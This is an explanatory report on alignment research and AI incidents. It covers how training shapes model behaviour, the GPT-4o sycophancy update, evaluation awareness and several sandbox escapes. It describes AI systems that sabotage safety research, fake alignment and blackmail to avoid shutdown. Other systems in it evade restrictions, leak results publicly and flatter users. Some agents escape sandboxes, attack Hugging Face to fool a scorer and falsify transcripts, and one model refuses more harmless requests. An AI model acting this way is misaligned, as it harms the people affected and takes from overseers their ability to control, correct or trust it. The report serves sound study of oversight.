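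The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also became misaligned in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses to simple questions about its goals. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

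The study shows that cheating in realistic environments can spread, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers picked environments with known loopholes and told the model about ways to exploit them. A normal training run has fewer loopholes, and developers close many of them.

If the model becomes malicious because cheating implies bad intent, removing that implication should remove the malice. MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompts saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in nearly every attempt, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. In a separate experiment that Anthropic lists among its alignment research, a model was trained on examples of cheating in which the prompts included instructions to cheat, and it did not learn to cheat at all without such instructions.

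About the closest this research comes to a rule that developers could apply in advance is that they should give the model an innocent reason for any bad behaviour the training data must contain. The control experiment with the security class suggested the rule, which then worked in a different kind of training. But the 75–90% range was measured rather than calculated, and nobody knows how much misalignment the method would leave in another model.

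### Cleaning the data

The obvious alternative is to remove the bad examples, as OpenAI did with its creature words. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) report that this often works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Google's Gemini trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotion, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

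The sample replies in its training data came from another model, known as the teacher. The teacher was the main cause of two of the traits, confusion about dates and blackmail. Engels and Nanda could remove each trait by having a different teacher write the replies to a small set of prompts, but deleting those same prompts did not remove it. They do not know which features of the remaining data made the traits persist.

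One possible explanation for the failure of data filters is "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, as long as the model that wrote the data started from the same parameters. Anthropic reports that training on good reasoning written by a misaligned model can produce a misaligned model. A developer who reads every example and finds nothing wrong may therefore still be surprised by how the trained model behaves. Engels and Nanda list seven possible explanations for the failure of filters, and researchers would presumably need fewer if they had a theory of training data.

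### Does good behaviour spread?

If bad examples can make a model worse in general, good ones might make it better in general. Two research groups tested this in early 2026 by training models on documents about AI, and got rather different results.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up an experiment by Cameron Tice and colleagues, who had worried that language models learn to misbehave from all the text online about misbehaving AI. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and made three versions:

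- The first studied 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens in all, in which an AI faces a choice and does the right thing.
- The second studied as many documents in which the AI does the wrong thing.
- The third skipped the stage.

All three versions then received the same reasoning training in mathematics and programming, but no safety training, which would have made the comparison less clear. On multiple-choice questions much like the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original experiment. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained without them. On tests of the models as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

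On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the version trained on good ones. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that training on text about misalignment, whether the examples are good or bad, might make the subject more salient to a model and so help the model learn good behaviour later. That could be right, but nobody proposed it before seeing the scores.

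Anthropic had more success. In 2025 it found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. In one, a model working with a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic got rid of the blackmailing behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether another part of training had produced it, or whether safety training had failed to cover such situations. They now mostly blame the gap in coverage. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 took place in chat, without tools, so it gave the model little guidance for working as an agent. The model relied instead on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.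 For instance, it behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The team first tried the obvious fix. They wrote thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies in which the assistant did not take the opportunity to misbehave. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

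| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 3 million | 19% |

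Every example in the second row showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test, but training on them barely helped. The advice data looked much less like the test, since the assistant faced no dilemma itself and took no action, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data of the more similar kind. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations, so its training had mostly improved its behaviour in situations like the test.

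Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. The 15% and 3% rows are good evidence for this because they compare similar dilemmas with and without the reasons. But in the last two rows, both sets of advice contained explanations, and the difference came from a rewrite that improved the quality of the advice. A developer who followed the rule "teach reasons" but skipped the rewrite would have got 19%.

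Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act, together with stories about admirable AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's documents had no lasting effect. The amount of text probably does not explain the difference, since Anthropic got a clear improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, far less than OpenAI used. A lack of reasons does not explain it either, because OpenAI's documents described why the AI had rejected the alternative. But the companies used different models and tests, and Anthropic's documents concerned Claude's character in particular. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning also aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI's aimed at mathematics and code. Any of these differences could matter,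 so a developer at another company who read both accounts could not tell which result to expect.

Other experiments have found good behaviour spreading widely. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on documents explaining its intended principles before fine-tuning it. Misbehaviour in scenarios like the blackmail test fell from 54% to 7%, while a method that used only fine-tuning reduced it to 14%. The same fine-tuning examples also generalised differently depending on which principles the model had studied first. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) gave over 5% of a reinforcement-learning mix to tasks that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, and scores improved on 44 of 53 alignment tests kept out of training. The model also refused 2.7% of harmless requests, up from 1.5%.

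In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less encouraging assessment. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Lindsey sees far more of Claude's training than outsiders do, and he was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. His assessment is compatible with that work, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best, on tests they had chosen as a case study, and warned that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

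Lindsey says his team needs interpretability partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Much of the team's recent work has instead investigated, after the fact, why Claude models did things such as attacking real computer systems.

Developers have no way to tell beforehand how far the effects of a given set of training examples will spread. They cannot assume that bad habits always spread and good ones never do. Training on a few million tokens of good advice changed behaviour in situations far from the training data, while 340 million tokens of bad examples had almost no effect after further training.

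### Forecasts made before training

Explanations found after the fact are easy to believe, so a test of foresight should ask people to commit to a judgement before they know the results. Betley and colleagues ran a small test of this kind before publishing. They showed researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

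*Teaching Claude Why* shows mixed success at prediction. Anthropic's team correctly expected documents about the constitution to help and gave three reasons in advance, but did not predict how large the effect would be. The team was surprised that the near-identical examples had only a weak effect, and that it helped to mention tools in training tasks that did not require them.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test so far. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, before and after. Some datasets taught a particular failure, some were harmless, and some mixed bad examples into ordinary training data. The forecasting question for each combination of model, dataset and failure is whether the training will raise the rate of that failure significantly, and by more than harmless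 training would.

They first asked 17 leading AI models these questions and gave them a sample of the training data. The models did little better than chance. Each was scored on how often it gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it did not, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 48% and 65%. Models asked to forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 45%.

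Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that combines four numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₀ + c₁α + c₂γ + c₃B + c₄b))

Here p is the forecast probability that the failure will appear, and α is how often it had appeared in other training runs. An AI agent reads the dataset and supplies γ, a rating of how coherently the data encourage the failure, and B, the highest such rating for any failure. The term b is how often the model shows the failure before training. The researchers fitted the constants c₀ to c₄ to results from 12 weaker models, then forecast the results for five stronger models trained on new datasets.

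This forecaster scored 80%. Almost all of its success came from B, so the best sign that a dataset will cause a particular failure is that it strongly encourages failure of any kind. That fits the earlier explanation of emergent misalignment, in which a model learns to act like a bad character and not just to make one mistake. An explanation found after the fact has now become part of a forecast, which is how a theory might start.

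The forecasts are still rough. When the researchers balanced the test so that the failure appeared in half the cases, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. In the unbalanced test, the failure appeared in about 22% of cases. If the forecaster misjudges good and bad cases at the same rate, a developer who used it to screen 1,000 cases, 220 of them bad, would flag 153 of the bad ones and 236 of the good ones. About 11% of the cases it cleared would still be bad. Halving the risk is useful, particularly since the forecast doesn't require training the new model, but it falls short of an engineering safety margin.

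The researchers also used the forecaster to decide which examples to delete from a set of ordinary conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples did better on the multiple-choice questions that the forecaster had learned to predict. In an audit of one model's behaviour in longer conversations, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Every dataset in the study had about 1,000 examples, far fewer than a company uses for a frontier model.

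Other researchers look inside the model. *From Data to Behavior* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that averages the internal activity the training data produce in a model. It then adds this average while the model, not yet trained on those data, answers questions, to imitate the effect of training. In one test on a model with 32 billion parameters, the paper reports that the method predicted a hidden change in 23.2% of responses, and that the change appeared in 63.4% after real training. The method predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the rate by a factor of nearly three. Simpler checks of the data's wording and meaning predicted no change.

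In the same study, such a forecast saved little time on a small training job. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the method took about 7 minutes on one chip, compared with 42 minutes to train the model and check its behaviour. Forecasts will matter more when training is expensive, or when developers want to avoid creating a misaligned model.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before narrow training, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) extends the idea to values and examines when training on one set of values will carry over to others. The aim is to help developers choose which values to teach, which would be a true design decision.

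### What a developer could use in advance

Experiments support several practices for a developer planning a training run: giving innocent reasons for any bad behaviour in the data, explaining why good behaviour is good, varying the settings, and not training on the test. A developer who ignored them would probably do worse. But these practices only indicate which way to change training, not by how much, and their limits are unknown. Kutasov and colleagues say that gaps in their understanding limit their ability to predict how their methods will behave in new settings.

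There is evidence that experience does little to help researchers predict which training changes will work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents worked on ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again, keeping what raised the scores. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results, as it should have if the researchers had good rules for predicting what would work.

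The comparison was somewhat unfair to people, since the agents could run many more trials. But it suggests that developers can manage without foresight when there is a good benchmark for the failure, as long as they check that any improvement holds elsewhere.

Foresight is weakest in reinforcement learning, where it would now be most useful. The forecasting studies that report results all concern supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer can read the examples before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples during training, so there is no finished dataset to inspect beforehand. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in such training make a trait more or less common. The researchers have checked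 it on several training pipelines. Such a measurement, taken early in a run, might reveal that a reward for nerdiness also encouraged mentions of goblins, although someone would still have to decide which traits to measure.

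## Do tests before release show how a model will behave in use?

Since developers cannot reliably foresee what a training change will do, they depend heavily on tests of the finished model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT. The update had done well on its tests, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI wanted the model to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memories of them, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its developers test many small changes separately, combine them, and then evaluate the combined model. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been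 limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to ordinary people was unlikely to fail them. OpenAI also tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it.

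That trial had the same flaw as the training, because the new reward favoured replies that earned a thumbs-up and the trial measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. People often like to hear that they are right, so a sycophantic model would do well in both.

The only warning came from the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good scores and happy users, and it decided to launch the model, which it later said was "the wrong call".

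OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday staff saw that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for about five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old model stopped the flattery but could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

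Afterwards OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the measured results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned early trials with volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates. Letting testers' judgement block a launch is probably the most useful of these reforms, because it would have given the testers' doubts more weight. The sycophancy tests can't detect other unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI had no test for mentions of goblins when these became more common in its models' answers later that year.

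### Replaying old conversations through a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that might catch such problems without anyone having to think of them first. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe four steps:

1. They sample recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and strip out identifying details.
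2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader counts the known kinds.
4. After release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model, so the team can check its forecasts.

If the grader finds 25 hateful replies in 100,000 simulated ones, the forecast for real use is 25 per 100,000.

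The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. About 700,000 of the conversations came from GPT-5.4 itself, and the team used these mainly to check its forecasts for that model, not for replays. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the fairest test because the team fixed them before looking at the real rates, although it had improved its method after the model's release. It made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

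OpenAI's usual tests include "challenging prompts", which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. They cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed on any of the prompts for that content, so they showed no change, even when the real rate rose 18-fold from a very low level. When the team included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

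The simulation also predicts actual rates, which the older tests were not designed to do. The table gives five of its forecasts for GPT-5.4, chosen to show the range of accuracy. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
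| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results is impressive, since the rate had tripled and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. In the last two rows, the team expected a large fall, but the rate rose. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, on calculator hacking.

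Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2 takes far less work than the simulation, and it would have predicted about as well overall. That assumption was closer for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the simulation did no better on the main statistical measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. The simulation was better at predicting larger changes. It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

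Large changes matter most, but a developer learns only after release which rates have changed a lot. Before release, a forecast of a big jump could mean either that the model has become worse or that the simulation is faulty. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make the method harder to trust when deciding whether to release a model.

Many of those errors may be fixable. To find their source, the team took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.4 generate the replies again. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the software it used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and says it has fixed the problem.

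### What the audit found

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. It was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations during the period. They found the behaviour when they audited simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have found it before release.

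They ran that audit in retrospect, though, and the behaviour was fairly common. They describe the result as limited evidence, and it is only one case. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. This suggests that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 replies in 100,000, but only if the audit detects everything that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

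Agents are harder to simulate than chat. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one session, reading and changing files, and a new model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it a copy of the original code, a record of the original session and examples of past responses. A judge model then compared real sessions with simulated ones and tried to pick out the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitator had none of these aids.

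Outside auditors have no access to private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With this data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An auditor could still make a rough forecast without the company's data, at least for chat with OpenAI's models.

### Why rare failures and new uses escape

A simulation can count only what happens in its sample. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance that it appears at least once in n conversations is

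1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of showing a failure that happens once in 10 million. Even a developer who saw the failure would have one example and no good estimate of its rate. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. By the 3/n rule from drug trials, if a million simulated conversations show no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures over a billion real conversations.

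Larger samples would help, as would more efficient sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failure seems likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces. They cite research on estimating rare outputs, including work by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Their approach requires some idea of where failures are likely.

New uses are a deeper problem. The overall rate of misbehaviour is

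sum over all situations of (how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it)

The simulation measures the second factor for the new model but takes the first from conversations with the old one. This works as long as people keep using ChatGPT in much the same way. If a new model can work unattended for a week, people will give it week-long tasks. Collecting more old conversations would not help, because none of them contain such tasks. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so it does not show what happens when a user reacts to that reply. However, simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

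The method probably handles sycophancy well, since it was common and appeared in ordinary conversations. It probably handles faults badly when an agent attempts a task that no earlier agent could, and OpenAI had an example of this within weeks.

### A model that worked for longer than its tests

OpenAI had built an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model and monitored how it behaved. In July 2026, the company wrote that earlier models had usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it and sometimes found one.

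The existing tests had missed this partly because their tasks were too short. OpenAI's controls also tended to check one action at a time, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable steps that added up to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. The model had been losing track of its instructions during long tasks, so the company trained it to remember them. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks a whole session and can stop it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

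This is a good example of learning from use, because few people had access, someone was monitoring the model, and OpenAI could switch it off. OpenAI found that improvements on tests built from real failures carried over to safer behaviour in use, but it could not say the same of its original tests. The evidence comes from the company's own replays of known failures, and a few weeks without incident cannot rule out rare failures.

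OpenAI also could not undo everything the model did. Once, the model posted its results on a public website, although its users had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI soon closed the post, but competitors in a public contest had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no harm and arguably some good, but a leaked password or dangerous method would have been just as hard to take back.

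### When a model recognises the test

A realistic task might still mislead testers if the model recognizes that someone is probably testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will behave worse in use than its test scores suggest.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed the model finished conversations and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the reasoning it wrote during tasks for remarks about being in an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about how it was being overseen or graded.

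| Source of the conversation | Model calls it a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test unprompted | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 identified nearly every traditional test when asked, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But it mentioned an alignment test unprompted in only about a quarter of the tests for scheming, so a developer who relied on such remarks could miss most cases where the model could tell it was being tested. Replayed conversations raised slightly less suspicion than real ones on all three measures, which strongly supports the simulation.

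A simple model shows how much awareness could distort a result. Let a be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and r₂ its rate when it does not. The rate that testers measure is

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested, and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.2%. If it is suspicious in only 5% of real situations, it will misbehave in 4.75% of them, about 24 times the measured rate. These figures are illustrative, and testers rarely know the true ones.

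Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported a blackmail rate of 0% on tests in which earlier models had sometimes resorted to blackmail. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that recognition, some misbehaviour returned, which suggests that the 0% rate was partly due to the model recognising the tests. Kutasov and colleagues later explained that Anthropic had also trained the model on similar scenarios. The rate alone therefore does not show how far the result reflects better values, recognition of the tests or practice on similar ones.

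Replaying real conversations avoids most of this difficulty, but only for situations that have already occurred. Developers have few if any real examples of some situations they want to test, such as a model getting a chance to sabotage its own safety tests. They have to invent these situations, and models are good at spotting invented ones, so testing is least realistic where a failure would matter most. In the experiments on GPT-5.2, a test built around sabotaging a safety evaluation produced reasoning about oversight in 96.5% of runs. Such reasoning does not always change what a model does, but testers who want to know how the model behaves without it could use only 35 runs in 1,000. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 35, by the 3/n rule its rate of misbehaviour without such reasoning could still be as high as about 8.6%.

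### A break-in during a test

If tests can miss a fault, safety depends on noticing it afterwards. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts monitoring in use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight, alongside audits before release. Monitoring and investigation faced their hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could attack computer systems. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

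METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible. They had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but believed the scoring program would check how they got them. They attacked mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

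METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of July 7 to 13. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their account of the main motive rests on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which is unusually direct but fallible evidence.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes warnings that came before the incident. Agents in training began leaving one another messages in May. Late that month an internal team saw this and also saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents were in contact again, and on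 July 11 they got into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it found that its own agents were responsible. By METR's figures, activity on the message board had already dropped sharply by the end of July 13, after many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI therefore discovered its agents' role too late to interrupt most of the attack on Hugging Face, though agents were still inside OpenAI's research systems.

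The test also exaggerated how the models would behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI had run them without the safeguards that protect its products. OpenAI later found that running them with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. To learn what a model could do without safeguards, developers have to remove them, which makes the test itself dangerous if the model is capable enough.

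OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' reasoning, were not running on these tests. The company says its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

### The two pauses

OpenAI's first response included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones. The company also began to require monitoring for all training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected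 to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

A second failure, on September 20, showed the limits of these measures. An agent was practising searches on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In its safety case for the training, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

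Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), work resumed in offline environments on October 1, after 11 days.

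### Catching errors in time

The four cases differ in how quickly OpenAI noticed the problem and in what it could put right.

| Case | Time until detection | Time until it stopped | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About 3 days | About 5 days | Advice people had already followed |
| Long-running model | Not published | Not published | Results posted in public |
| Hugging Face break-in | 8 days, and over 7 weeks from the first signs | Attack had largely died down before detection | Exposure of private data |
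| September escape | 15 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes | Anything sent to the outside service |

OpenAI could restore or restrict the model in every case. The consequences outside the model were much harder to reverse, and they depended on how much had happened by then. A developer can prevent a particular harm only if

time to detect + time to stop < time the model needs to do the harm

In July the agents broke into Hugging Face less than three days after re-establishing contact, and OpenAI took about eleven days to notice. If OpenAI had responded in under three hours, as it did in September, it could have stopped them before the break-in. That margin will shrink if agents get faster, and a three-hour response would be too slow to prevent a harm that takes minutes. OpenAI has since introduced a control that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an order, but this shortens only OpenAI's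 response time.

Defenders of trial and release can point to a record of improvement. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers need limited releases, close monitoring and the ability to pause. All four failures led to specific repairs, and two led the company to halt valuable work. Detection time fell from days to minutes between July and September. Waiting for better tests would not have revealed most of these problems, because nobody knew what to test for until the models were running.

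Critics think luck played a part in the same events. One of the investigators of the July attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. The agents were easy to study because they left tens of thousands of messages and reasoned in readable language. More careful agents might have left investigators much less to find, and these agents were already trying to conceal what they did. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

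These cases, which resulted from unforeseen situations and failed controls, are less useful to people who hope for a theory of deep learning. Forecasts like those of Williams and colleagues are more useful to them, because each gives a numerical prediction before release whose error can be measured afterwards. A theory of behaviour would have to predict more accurately than these forecasts, and would be most valuable for rare cases that a simulation cannot cover.

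The September incident is a bigger problem than July's for defenders of building first and correcting errors. They can accept new kinds of failure, but their policy has to stop old ones from recurring. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening the barriers between its models and the internet, and that the upgrades proved insufficient. The agent got through a different gap, so this was not quite the same error, and this time OpenAI noticed within minutes. But the company had written down its assumption that the barrier would hold, and learned it was false when a model got past it.

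## How reliable are released models?

Escapes and break-ins are rare. A more common problem is that a released model does a job correctly one day and gets the same job wrong the next. Benchmarks usually report average accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right when it tries each one once. Two models with the same average can differ greatly in reliability.

### Average accuracy and reliability

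Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts, which they drew from safety standards in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries:

- A consistent agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. An airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two is inconsistent.
- A robust agent copes with small changes, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription".
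- A predictable agent gives some sign of when it is likely to be wrong, so that people know what to check.
- A safe agent, in their narrow sense, does limited harm when it fails. Misfiling a document is a smaller failure than deleting it.

An agent that usually succeeds can still be unreliable over repeated attempts or many steps. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To complete 90% of such jobs, it would have to get 99.9% of the steps right.

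Both calculations assume that failures occur at random. But an agent might handle nine kinds of request perfectly and always fail at the tenth. Its average would still be 90%, but it would also have a 90% chance of handling a randomly chosen request correctly five times in a row. Its users could learn to do the tenth kind by hand. The 37% figure may also be too low for a real job, because agents sometimes notice a mistake and correct it.

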